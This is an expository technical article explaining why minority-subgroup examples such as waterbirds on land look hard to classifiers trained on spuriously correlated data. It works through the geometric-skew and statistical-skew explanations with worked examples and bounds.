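# Why minority-subgroup examples look hard to classifiers under distribution shift

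## Subgroups, misleading cues and two senses of a hard example

An image classifier is a model that assigns labels to pictures. Developers fit it to a large set of pictures with known labels, then test it on other pictures. It can label nearly all of the test pictures correctly and still fail quite consistently on one uncommon kind. The usual example is a cow in an unusual place. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service three photographs of cows. The service identified a cow on an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence. Its top five labels for one beach photograph included no animal, and the closest label for the other was "mammal".

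Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagined a training set in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a very low training error on such data by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it will then misclassify a plainly visible cow on sand.

In this example, the animal's shape is the *core feature*, which determines the label in every setting. The background is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label in training but may not at test time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call core features "invariant" and define them as the features used by whichever classifier has the lowest worst-case error over all the settings it might face. "Spurious" has an older meaning in statistics, where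 it describes a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found that very few rely on the causal definition. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful for prediction. For example, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so neither causes the other, but their correlation is stable enough to help predict the tide. For the cow, it matters whether the correlation between background and label will hold in new pictures.

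Crossing two animals with two backgrounds gives four groups. Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, because their background agrees with the label, and cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups. The distribution shift here is a change in how often these combinations occur. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models the training data as a mixture, Σ α_g P_g, and the test data as another, Σ β_g P_g. The distribution of pictures within group g, P_g, is the same in both mixtures, while the proportions α and β differ. For example, cows on sand look the same after the shift but make up a larger share of the pictures.

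### What ordinary training converges to

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples, regardless of group. ERM is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an example x by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, w·x, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign. The *margin* of an example is its score multiplied by its true label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The logistic loss for a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 3.05 when m is −3, 0.69 when m is 0 and 0.05 when m is 3. Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

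Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights gives every training example a positive margin. The loss then has no minimum. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. But predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector, and infinitely many directions separate the data, so we need to know which one gradient descent ends up with.

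*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent approaches the direction of the *max-margin classifier*, the linear classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 using the smallest weights. An example's distance from the decision boundary equals its margin divided by the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights correspond to the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. The closer the nearest example is to the boundary, the larger the weights must be. If it lies 0.5 away, the weight vector must have length 2; if it lies 0.1 away, the length must be 10.

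The convergence comes from the shape of the loss. Once margins are large, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to roughly e^(−m). Suppose one example's margin is half another's. When the weights have grown until those margins are 10 and 20, the first example's contribution is about 22,000 times as large as the second's. Only the examples nearest the boundary still affect the weights, so the final direction is a combination of those examples alone, as is the max-margin solution.

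The direction of the weights converges slowly to that of the max-margin solution ŵ. After t steps, the weights equal ŵ log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving the gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A classifier may therefore rely on the background either because the max-margin solution does or because training stopped long before the weights approached that solution's direction.

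The theorem covers linear classifiers trained by plain gradient descent without added regularisation. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam lead to different solutions. *Position* (2026) recounts later work that extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. For the large pretrained networks used on photographs, the result indicates how training tends to behave but doesn't guarantee it.

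### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence about minority groups comes from two image data sets. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, Waterbirds, which was made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background. In the test set, each class is split evenly between land and water, so the share of mismatched pictures rises from 5% to 50%.

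The second is a hair-colour task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The label is blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is whether the person is a man or a woman. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the count for every group.

| Data set | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
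| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Not blond, man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond, woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond, man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

CelebA fits the cow-and-camel pattern less neatly than Waterbirds does. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so being a man is strong evidence of not being blond. But being a woman does not predict blond hair the way a water background predicts a waterbird, since women who are not blond are the largest group. In practice, the minority group in CelebA means blond men. They are about as rare in the test set as in training, so researchers study the effect of a shift by scoring each group separately.

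Scoring each group separately gives *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. For example, a test set of 1,000 photographs might contain 480 cows on grass, 480 camels on sand, 20 cows on sand and 20 camels on grass. If a classifier gets 475 right in each of the two large groups, 8 of the cows on sand and 14 of the camels on grass, its average accuracy is 97.2% but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. If the four groups became equally common, its average would drop to about 77%. No mixture of the same four groups could push the average below 40%, which is the main argument for reporting worst-group accuracy. The figure can still mislead, for instance when the worst group has few test images.

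Sagawa and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, until it fitted its training data. On Waterbirds, average test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. The network had fitted all or nearly all of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but what it learned from them did not carry over to new ones.

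Those figures are several years old, and the size of the gap depends considerably on the training procedure. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA with ordinary training, by trying 50 combinations of settings and keeping the one that did best on the worst group of a validation set. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a method built on vision-language models that stays above 90% on Waterbirds even when the training set contains no minority examples. Because the failure varies this much with the training procedure, it cannot be entirely a fixed property of the pictures, although part of it might be.

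### Two senses of "hard"

Calling a waterbird on land a "hard example" can mean two different things. An example is *hard for the model* if a particular trained model gives it a high loss or the wrong label. It is *hard from the core feature* if it lies close to the class boundary based on the core feature alone. A cow standing in full profile on a beach is easy from the core feature, and Arjovsky and colleagues call such pictures "easy examples", but it is hard for a model that relies on the background. A cow half hidden behind a hedge in a green field is hard from the core feature because little of its shape is visible, but the same model labels it correctly because of the grass.

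How hard an example is for a model depends on the model. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) notes that a logistic regression and a large convolutional network would give the same examples very different difficulty scores. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) also found that the ranking of difficulty varied between models, and saw no clear way, short of training a model, to tell what will be difficult for it. Difficulty also depends on when it is measured. At the end of the training runs on Waterbirds, the network labelled the 56 waterbirds on land correctly, so by the simplest test they would have looked easy. Some researchers therefore use a measure that covers the course of training. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes one such measure, the number of training iterations before the model gets an example right and keeps getting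 it right.

Measuring hardness from the core feature also requires a model, even though it sounds more objective, because distance to the boundary depends on having a boundary and a way to represent shape. This is not a problem in the simplified tasks used in theoretical work, where the core feature is a separate set of numbers. In a photograph, shape and background are not recorded separately, so anyone who claims that blond men are hard from the core feature has to estimate that hardness, for example with a classifier trained on data in which the spurious feature carries no information.

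The dispute is over which kind of hardness explains the failures on minority groups. If minority examples are hard to classify from the core feature, a model that ignored the background would also do poorly on them, and the remedy would be better images or better recognition of shape. If they are hard only for the trained model, the cause is what it learned from the mixture of groups in its training data. The difference matters when people choose training data by difficulty, because discarding the hardest examples as noise could remove the only images of cows on sand. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) investigates how choosing data this way relates to spurious correlations.

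Nagarajan and colleagues study tasks that bear on this dispute. They require that the core feature predict the label perfectly, that its distribution stay the same in every setting, and that, within a class, it be independent of the spurious feature. The last condition means that cows on sand have the same range of shapes as cows on grass, so the minority group is no harder to classify from the core feature than the majority. Linear classifiers trained in the ordinary way can still come to rely on the spurious feature. The theorems concern this reliance rather than example difficulty, but a short inference from them is that minority examples can look hard solely because of what the model has learned. It is less certain how far this inference applies to real data. Waterbirds comes fairly close to meeting the independence condition, since its makers took the birds and the scenes from different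 photographs. In CelebA, the face, hair and lighting in each image come from the same photograph, so the condition may not hold.

There are four explanations for why minority examples look hard, and more than one may be true of the same data set. Nagarajan and colleagues blame skews in the data. Using the spurious feature lets a model fit the many majority examples with smaller weights overall, and the number of those examples pulls gradient descent towards the feature early in training. Idrissi and colleagues describe a model that uses the spurious feature for the majority and memorises each minority example by its incidental noise, which doesn't help it classify new minority examples. A third explanation is simplicity bias, which Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* as the tendency of deep networks to favour simpler patterns, such as a background,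 over more complex ones, such as an animal's shape, even when both predict the label equally well. Finally, some subgroups may really be harder, in which case a gap between groups would remain even if every group were equally common and there were no misleading cue.

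## The geometric explanation: many majority examples make the cue worth using

When a bird's shape is an unreliable guide to its class, we should expect a classifier to use the background too, because it supplies information that shape lacks. Suppose shape and background each give a noisy reading of the label, with independent noise. The most accurate rule adds the two readings, weighting each by one over the variance of its noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for shape and 2 for the background, the weights are 1 and 0.25.

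Nagarajan and colleagues point out that many earlier theories of spurious correlation work this way and stop applying when the core feature is perfect. If the noise in shape shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights become 100 and 0.25, and with no noise at all the most accurate rule ignores the background. Theories based on simplicity bias assume that the spurious feature, or *cue* for short, also predicts every training label. Waterbirds violates that assumption because its training set includes minority examples, yet networks still rely on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore looked for a cause of failure that would remain in tasks where the core feature predicts every training label and the cue does not.

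### Tasks designed to be easy

They call a task "easy-to-learn" if it meets five constraints, each of which excludes a simpler reason for a classifier to fail.

| Constraint | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|
| The core feature predicts the label perfectly in every setting | The cue adds information that the core feature lacks |
| The core feature has the same distribution in every setting | Test examples lie closer to the true boundary than the training examples did |
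| Within a class, the cue is independent of the core feature | A pattern links the two in training and breaks later |
| The cue is a single number with two possible values in training, +B and −B | Many weak cues add up to a strong one |
| The core feature and the cue occupy separate inputs | An input that carries the core feature also carries the cue |

Requiring a stable core feature excludes failures that involve no cue. Suppose the true boundary lies at −0.5, the positive training examples lie at 2 and 3, and the negative ones lie at −2 and −3. The max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0, midway between the nearest examples of the two classes, so it mislabels a positive test example at −0.4. A photograph of a half-hidden cow could cause this kind of error on any background.

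Two experiments show why the constraints on the cue matter. In one, Nagarajan and colleagues added a second channel to images of handwritten digits. Each pixel in that channel agreed with the label only slightly more often than chance (55% of the time in one training set and 60% in another), but the sum of the channel's pixels almost always matched the label. When all of these pixels disagreed with the label at test time, accuracy fell to zero.

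The other experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers drew a line through one colour channel of every image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27 points, to an average of 57.6%, with wide variation between runs. That channel also contained a faint copy of the picture, so changes in the line could affect a network that used this copy. When the researchers erased the picture from the channel and left only the line, brightening the line did not lower accuracy.

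### Why the four-point version doesn't fail

The simplest task that meets all five constraints has four distinct points. The core feature is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background cue is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the core feature has weight w and the cue has weight s, the margin is w + s for a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and w − s for a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

The max-margin classifier minimizes w² + s² while keeping both margins, w + s and w − s, at least 1. Any nonzero weight s on the background lowers one of the margins, so w must grow to compensate. The minimum is therefore at w = 1 and s = 0. The group proportions don't affect this result, so a million cows on grass and a single cow on sand still give s = 0. The condition on w − s disappears only when the training set contains no minority examples, and the solution then becomes w = s = 0.5.

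Max-margin classifiers fail on richer data that meet the same constraints, even though gradient descent approaches a classifier that handles the four points correctly. This is puzzling because the four points seem to capture everything important about cows and camels.

Nagarajan and colleagues showed this by training a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in the MNIST dataset. They multiplied the 784 pixel values of each image by a random matrix and set the negative results to zero. This gave 50,000 numbers per image, which served as the core feature and were enough for a linear classifier to separate all the training images, of which there were at most 6,400. They then added one more number as the cue, either +100 or −100, about a tenth of the length of the core vector. The cue agreed with the label in 50% to 100% of training images, depending on the run,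 but always disagreed at test time. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the agreement in training rose. The same thing happened with two classes from CIFAR-10.

Both the digit task and the four-point task satisfy the constraints, so the difference between them must come from the core feature. All cows in the four-point data have the same shape, whereas handwritten digits vary, and some fives look a lot like threes.

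### Larger training sets need larger weights

To see the effect of this variety, the researchers fitted max-margin classifiers to the core features alone, using training sets of different sizes up to 6,400 images. The weight vector was longer for larger training sets, which means that the nearest example was closer to the boundary.

Adding training examples can never shrink the smallest weights that satisfy all the classifier's conditions, because each example adds another condition. The weights can stay the same, as they do in the four-point data no matter how many copies of the points one adds. In the experiment with digits, they keep growing.

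Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, suppose that one in 100 waterbirds, both on land and on water, has an unusual shape that puts it very close to the boundary. There would be a 57% chance that the 56 training images of waterbirds on land included none of these birds, but only about a 1 in 40,000 chance that the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water included none.

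A classifier that uses only shape therefore needs fairly small weights to fit the minority group and much larger weights to fit the whole training set. This gap is the *geometric skew*. Contrary to the usual picture, the majority group is harder to fit using the core feature alone, because its nearest example is closer to the boundary, even though a typical majority bird is no harder to recognise than a typical minority bird. Slides for a later talk by Nagarajan and colleagues describe the majority group's margin on the core feature as "tiny" and the minority group's as "large".

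### A worked example

Suppose the cue is still +1 or −1, but the birds now vary in shape. Each bird has a core value, measured so that a positive number points to the correct class. The nearest majority bird has a core value of 0.2, and the nearest minority bird has a value of 1.

Without the cue, the classifier needs a core weight of 5 to give the majority bird a margin of 1 from shape alone. That weight gives the nearest minority bird a margin of 5, far more than the required 1.

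With the cue, the conditions are 0.2w + s ≥ 1 for the majority bird and w − s ≥ 1 for the minority bird. At the smallest weights, both hold with equality. Adding the two equations gives 1.2w = 2, so the core weight is 1.667 and the cue weight is 0.667. The length of the weight vector is about 1.80, compared with 5 for the classifier that uses shape alone. The cue supplies two thirds of the majority bird's margin. It lowers the minority bird's margin from 5 to 1, which still meets the condition.

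Every training bird now has a margin of at least 1, so the classifier makes no errors on its training data. A new bird with a core value of 0.3 scores 0.5 + 0.667 = 1.167 on its usual background and gets the right label, but on the rare background it scores 0.5 − 0.667 = −0.167 and gets the wrong one. The classifier without the cue would have given it 1.5 on either background. The bird's shape is the same in both pictures, so the error comes entirely from the weight on the background.

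If two birds have identical shapes but only one is on its usual background, their margins differ by twice the cue weight, 1.333 here. A measure of difficulty based on margin or loss would rank the one on the unusual background as harder.

Shape still affects which minority birds the classifier gets wrong. On the rare background, it mislabels all birds with a core value below 0.4, which are somewhat unusual in shape, and no others. The explanation also depends on some majority birds being close to the boundary on the core feature, because otherwise the cue would help little or not at all.

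### The bounds on the cue's weight

The result that Nagarajan and colleagues call Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to any easy-to-learn task. Let ‖w_min‖ be the length of the smallest weight vector that uses only core features and gives every minority example a margin of at least 1. Let ‖w_all‖ be the corresponding length for the whole training set. If the cue is +1 or −1, its weight w_sp in the max-margin classifier satisfies

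1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1.

The proof of the lower bound compares the lengths of two classifiers' weight vectors. The first classifier relies on the cue. It gives the cue a weight of 1 and adds twice w_min, the weights that fit the minority group using core features. Each minority example then gets at least 2 from the core features and loses 1 to the cue, which leaves a margin of at least 1. Each majority example gets 1 from the cue alone. This works as long as the correction for the minority doesn't push any majority example to the wrong side, which the full proof adds as a condition. On the digits and on CIFAR-10, the condition made little difference to the size of the weights. The combined classifier has length √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²), and the max-margin classifier can't be longer than that.

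Now suppose the max-margin classifier gave the cue only a small weight s. The cue would then add at most s to any margin, and the core features would have to supply at least 1 − s on every training example. That costs at least (1 − s)‖w_all‖. If ‖w_all‖ is large, a small s would make the classifier longer than the combined one, which is impossible. Hence

w_sp ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²) / ‖w_all‖.

This version from the full proof is usually tighter than the simplified one. In the worked example, ‖w_min‖ is 1 and ‖w_all‖ is 5, so the full version gives 0.553 and the simplified one gives 0.106. The actual cue weight is 0.667.

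The upper bound comes from the minority examples. A positive cue weight s lowers each of their margins by s, so the core features must contribute at least 1 + s to each margin. This requires core weights with a norm of at least (1 + s)‖w_min‖. The max-margin classifier's norm can't exceed ‖w_all‖, since the classifier that uses only core features is always available. Rearranging gives the bound, which is 4 in the worked example and so quite loose. It becomes informative when ‖w_min‖ and ‖w_all‖ are close. If they are equal, there is no geometric skew and the cue weight must be zero.

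The table varies the worked example by moving the nearest majority bird while the nearest minority bird stays at 1.

| Core value of nearest majority bird | Core weight needed without the cue | Cue weight | Bounds from the full proof | Core values mislabelled on the rare background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.333 | 0 to 1 | Below 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.667 | 0.553 to 4 | Below 0.4 |
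| 0.05 | 20 | 0.905 | 0.888 to 19 | Below 0.475 |

The top row behaves like the four-point data. As the majority group gets closer to the boundary, the cue weight rises towards 1. Changing the background lowers a margin by twice the cue weight, so with a cue weight of 1 it can turn a margin of 1 into −1.

The theorem contains no count of examples, but it explains why stronger correlations do more damage. As the correlation rises, the minority group shrinks and so does ‖w_min‖, which raises the lower bound. When the groups are nearly equal in size, the two lengths tend to be close, and the upper bound pushes the cue weight towards zero. The lengths depend on the variety of examples in each group, so copying one majority picture a thousand times would change neither.

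The theorem also limits only the weight on the cue, not the error rate, which depends on how many test examples have core values low enough for the cue to outweigh them. In the worked example, the classifier would make no errors on a test set with no birds with core values below 0.4, even though it relied on the background just as much.

The size of the cue matters as well. Suppose the background in the worked example were ten times fainter, with values of +0.1 and −0.1. The smallest weights would then be 4 on the core feature and 2 on the cue. The cue would add or subtract only 0.2, and the bird with a core value of 0.3 would score 1.0 on the rare background and get the right label. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this holds generally. If we rewrite the max-margin problem so that every direction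 in the data has the same variance, the penalty for using a direction is divided by its original variance, so features that vary a lot are penalized less. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) uses the same fact in a rival account, in which the cue's scale keeps the penalty for using it low and the classifier uses noise to fit the examples that the cue gets wrong.

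### Experiments beyond the digits

The theorem covers linear classifiers with fixed features. Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for the same failure in neural networks, first in a ten-class version of the cow-and-camel problem. They drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images and assigned one pattern of lines to each class. Half of the training images had the pattern for their class, and the rest had one of the nine other patterns, chosen at random. A ResNet reached 84.6% accuracy on images like those in training and 72.5% when the lines were no longer associated with the class.

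A network's margin is harder to define than a linear classifier's, so the researchers measured how far the network's weights moved from their starting values before it fitted the data. For a fully connected network on the digits, this distance grew with the number of training images. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, it also grew when the step size was fixed, but it levelled off when the step size shrank during training. The researchers regard the fixed step size as the fairer comparison because a shrinking one limits how far the weights can move. This evidence is still less direct than the evidence for linear classifiers.

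The drop of 12 points also doesn't isolate the effect of geometry. Nagarajan and colleagues note that any network trained by gradient descent is likely to suffer from the unequal number of examples as well as from the geometric skew. The network in this experiment fails roughly as the geometric argument predicts, but other explanations predict the same failure.

A more surprising experiment used photographs of cats and dogs in which colour had nothing to do with the label. The researchers emptied the red channel and divided each picture's brightness between green and blue. Most pictures had 95% of their brightness in blue and 5% in green. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish, with those proportions reversed. At test time, all the pictures were greenish, and accuracy fell by at least 20 points, to about 58%, which is little better than guessing.

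The researchers found a hidden cue in this dataset, where no visible cue predicted the label. Adding the green and blue channels recovers the original picture whatever its tint, so the sum works as a core feature. Subtracting green from blue gives a slightly dimmer copy of the picture if the image is bluish and a negative of that copy if it is greenish. Weights that tell cats from dogs using this difference are therefore right for most bluish images but tend to be wrong for greenish ones. Because training included so few greenish images, the geometric argument predicts that a classifier will use the difference as well as the sum. The failure diminished when the researchers raised the greenish share to 10%, as the argument predicts.

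The greenish pictures show the same animals in the same poses as the other pictures and differ only in tint. But someone who looked for minority groups by checking the training set for a correlation between colour and label would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the greenish pictures were inherently harder.

The remaining experiment comes closest to the theorem, because it used a linear max-margin classifier on non-image data. The task was to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity, using 20 features such as height, weight and eating habits. The cue was whether a person mainly used public transport. In the original data, this agreed with the label 47% of the time, which is close to chance. A max-margin classifier trained on those data gave the cue a weight equal to 0.8% of the length of its weight vector and labelled every test example correctly.

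The researchers then selected a biased training set of 591 people, in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 and disagreed for 10. The cue's weight rose to 12% of the total length. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the cue agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. They also confirmed that the weights needed to fit the data without the cue grew with the size of the training set.

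The classifier in this experiment was the max-margin classifier itself, so the result can't come from stopping gradient descent too early. That makes it better evidence for the geometric explanation than the network experiments are. However, the theorem assumes that the cue is independent of the core features, and here it was not independent of the supposed core features. The data set records each person's usual means of transport as five yes-or-no features, and only one of them, public transport, was the cue. Someone who doesn't drive, cycle, walk or ride a motorbike must use public transport, so the other four features together carry the same information. The cue's 12% share therefore probably understates how much the classifier relied on transport.

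### What the explanation leaves open

The largest gap in the explanation is why the weights grow. Nagarajan and colleagues take the growth as an observed fact and state in a footnote that they don't explain it. Everything in the theorem depends on the ratio between two lengths, which the five constraints don't fix. For example, the four-point data meet all five constraints and have no geometric skew.

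The theorem's lower bound on the cue weight is also above zero only if fitting the whole training set takes weights more than twice as large as fitting the minority group alone. With a minority share of 5%, as in Waterbirds, the required weights would have to more than double as the number of examples rose twentyfold. Smaller growth can still lead to reliance on the cue, as the row for 0.5 in the table shows, but the theorem then allows a cue weight of zero.

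Growth also doesn't have to continue indefinitely. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) used simulated data in which no example could lie closer than 0.1 to the boundary on the core feature. As the sample grew, the minority group's margin on that feature shrank to 0.1 and stayed there. Once both groups are large enough to reach such a limit, the geometric skew disappears, even if one group is still much larger than the other. The explanation therefore works best when the minority group is small in absolute terms. It fits a group of 56 birds better than a group of 50,000 that makes up 5% of a larger collection.

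Other theoretical work derives the margin for particular kinds of data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the statistics of extreme values to show that larger groups reach closer to the boundary when the data have tails, as a bell curve does, but not when they are spread evenly over a fixed range. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact formula for the margin when the features follow a bell curve and both the number of features and the number of examples are very large. The margin depends on the ratio of features to examples and is positive only when that ratio is above a threshold. With a fixed set of features, adding examples eventually lowers the ratio below the threshold, and no linear classifier then fits every example.

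That result supports the growth of the weights in one setting, where the task isn't easy to learn because the labels are partly random. No core feature predicts them perfectly, and some of the growth comes from fitting the noise. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, extended the formula to random features like those in the digit experiment. Their proof requires a smooth function, whereas the digit experiment used one that sets negative numbers to zero, but they expect the result to hold without that requirement. The proof also assumes that the original inputs follow a bell curve, which pixels in handwritten digits do not.

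Another limitation is that Nagarajan and colleagues created every shift themselves, by adding a cue to the data or by choosing a biased sample. They did this because measuring the geometric skew means removing the cue and refitting the classifier to what is left, which requires knowing exactly what the cue is. This is rarely possible in realistic datasets with natural shifts, because nobody can say precisely which part of a photograph is the spurious feature. The experiments therefore show that geometric skew can cause failures on digits, small photographs and health records, but they don't measure how much of the failure on ordinary photographs it accounts for.

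Skews of any kind may not explain the whole drop in performance under distribution shift. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a data set without any source of spurious correlation they could think of among its interpretable factors. Classifiers still did worse on shifted data than on data like their training set. The remaining gap could come from correlations that people don't notice, like the one between the colour channels in the cat and dog pictures, or from something other than correlation.

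## The statistical explanation: training stops before the cue is unlearned

The geometric explanation concerns the max-margin classifier, but gradient descent approaches that classifier's direction only after extremely long training. Developers stop far sooner, and their classifier can rely on the cue even when the max-margin classifier for the same data ignores it.

Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrated this on the four-point cow-and-camel data. They trained a linear classifier on 2,048 examples drawn from the four points and tracked how much of the weight vector's length came from the background. In theory this share falls to zero, but it stayed well above zero even after long training, and was higher when the majority group was larger. Both groups lie equally far from the boundary on the core feature, so geometry can't be the cause. The groups differ only in size, an imbalance called the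 *statistical skew*.

### The first steps

Suppose training starts with all the weights at zero. Every example then has a margin of zero and the same loss, so each pushes equally hard on the weights, in the direction that raises its own margin. All the examples push the core weight up. Majority examples also push the cue weight up, while minority examples push it down.

Slides for the later talk by Nagarajan and colleagues show 45 cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 45 camels on sand and 5 camels on grass. Ninety examples push the cue weight up and 10 push it down, so the net push is 80% as strong as the push on the core weight. In general, if a fraction p of the examples belong to the majority and the cue takes the values +B and −B, the first steps push the cue weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. This is zero for balanced groups and 0.9B for Waterbirds, where p is 0.95.

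The pressure to rely on the cue weakens later in training, because majority examples reach large margins sooner and then have little loss. Each minority example then affects the weights more than each majority example does. But by this time all the losses are small, so the weights change slowly.

### Solving the four-point case

The four-point data are simple enough to solve exactly. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, e^(−m) for a margin m, which is almost the same as the logistic loss once margins are large. They also let the gradient descent steps become very small and measure training time t as the step size times the number of steps. With a step size of 0.001, reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps.

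With B equal to 1, a core weight w and a cue weight s again give majority examples a margin of w + s and minority examples a margin of w − s. Under the exponential loss, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to its loss, so the weights change at the rates

dw/dt = p e^(−(w+s)) + (1 − p) e^(−(w−s))

ds/dt = p e^(−(w+s)) − (1 − p) e^(−(w−s)).

Adding the two equations removes the minority term and leaves d(w + s)/dt = 2p e^(−(w+s)). Subtracting them removes the majority term in the same way. The solutions are

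w + s = ln(1 + 2pt) and w − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The table gives the values for p = 0.9.

| Training time t | Core weight | Cue weight | Cue weight divided by core weight | Minority loss divided by majority loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 9.0 |

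Gradient descent never unlearns the cue here. The cue weight rises throughout training and levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.10. The ratio in the fourth column falls only because the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of t. Reducing the ratio to 0.01 would take a training time of about 10⁴⁸.

The cue weight levels off because its gradient is the difference between the two groups' total losses. There are nine times as many majority examples, so the totals are equal once each minority example has nine times the loss of a majority example. The cue weight then stops changing.

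The ratio of a minority example's loss to a majority example's follows from Nagarajan and colleagues' solution, though they don't discuss it. A majority example's loss is 1/(1 + 2pt) and a minority example's is 1/(1 + 2(1 − p)t), so the ratio tends to p/(1 − p) as t grows. The cows on sand have exactly the same core feature as the cows on grass, but ranking the examples by loss would still put every minority example above every majority example, and further training would not change the order.

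A measure based on learning speed would give the same ranking. Majority examples reach a loss of 0.1 at t = 5, and minority examples at t = 45. Without the background cue, every example would reach it at t = 9. The cue therefore makes the minority look harder and also makes the majority look easier.

However, the classifier labels all four points correctly as soon as training begins, because the core weight always exceeds the cue weight. The minority examples are hard only in that their loss is high. The classifier can mislabel a test example only if its core feature is weaker or its cue is stronger than in training. For instance, if the background cue were ten times as strong at test time, the classifier would mislabel the minority examples at t = 1,000 but label them correctly at t = 1,000,000.

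The size of the cue also matters during training. In the solution above, each group's margin depends only on that group's share of the data, because majority examples help the minority by raising the core weight exactly as much as they hurt it by raising the cue weight. With a larger cue, the harm exceeds the help. If the background were 1.5 times as large as the core feature, with p still at 0.9, minority margins would at first fall below zero, and the classifier would mislabel every minority example early in training.

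*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds a similar pattern in its model of early training, where the initial push on the cue has the same 2p − 1 form. In this model, learning always slows for the majority group, but minority margins can change faster and faster if the cue is strong enough.

### Theorem 2

The result that Nagarajan and colleagues call Theorem 2 extends the analysis to any easy-to-learn task, provided that the data have no geometric skew. They ensure this by requiring the core features of the training examples to have exactly the same distribution in both groups. The theorem compares how much the cue and the core features contribute to an example's score. If w_sp is the cue's weight and w_core is the vector of core weights, then after sufficiently long training

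Ω( ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ) ≤ w_sp B / |w_core · x_core| ≤ O( ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln t ).

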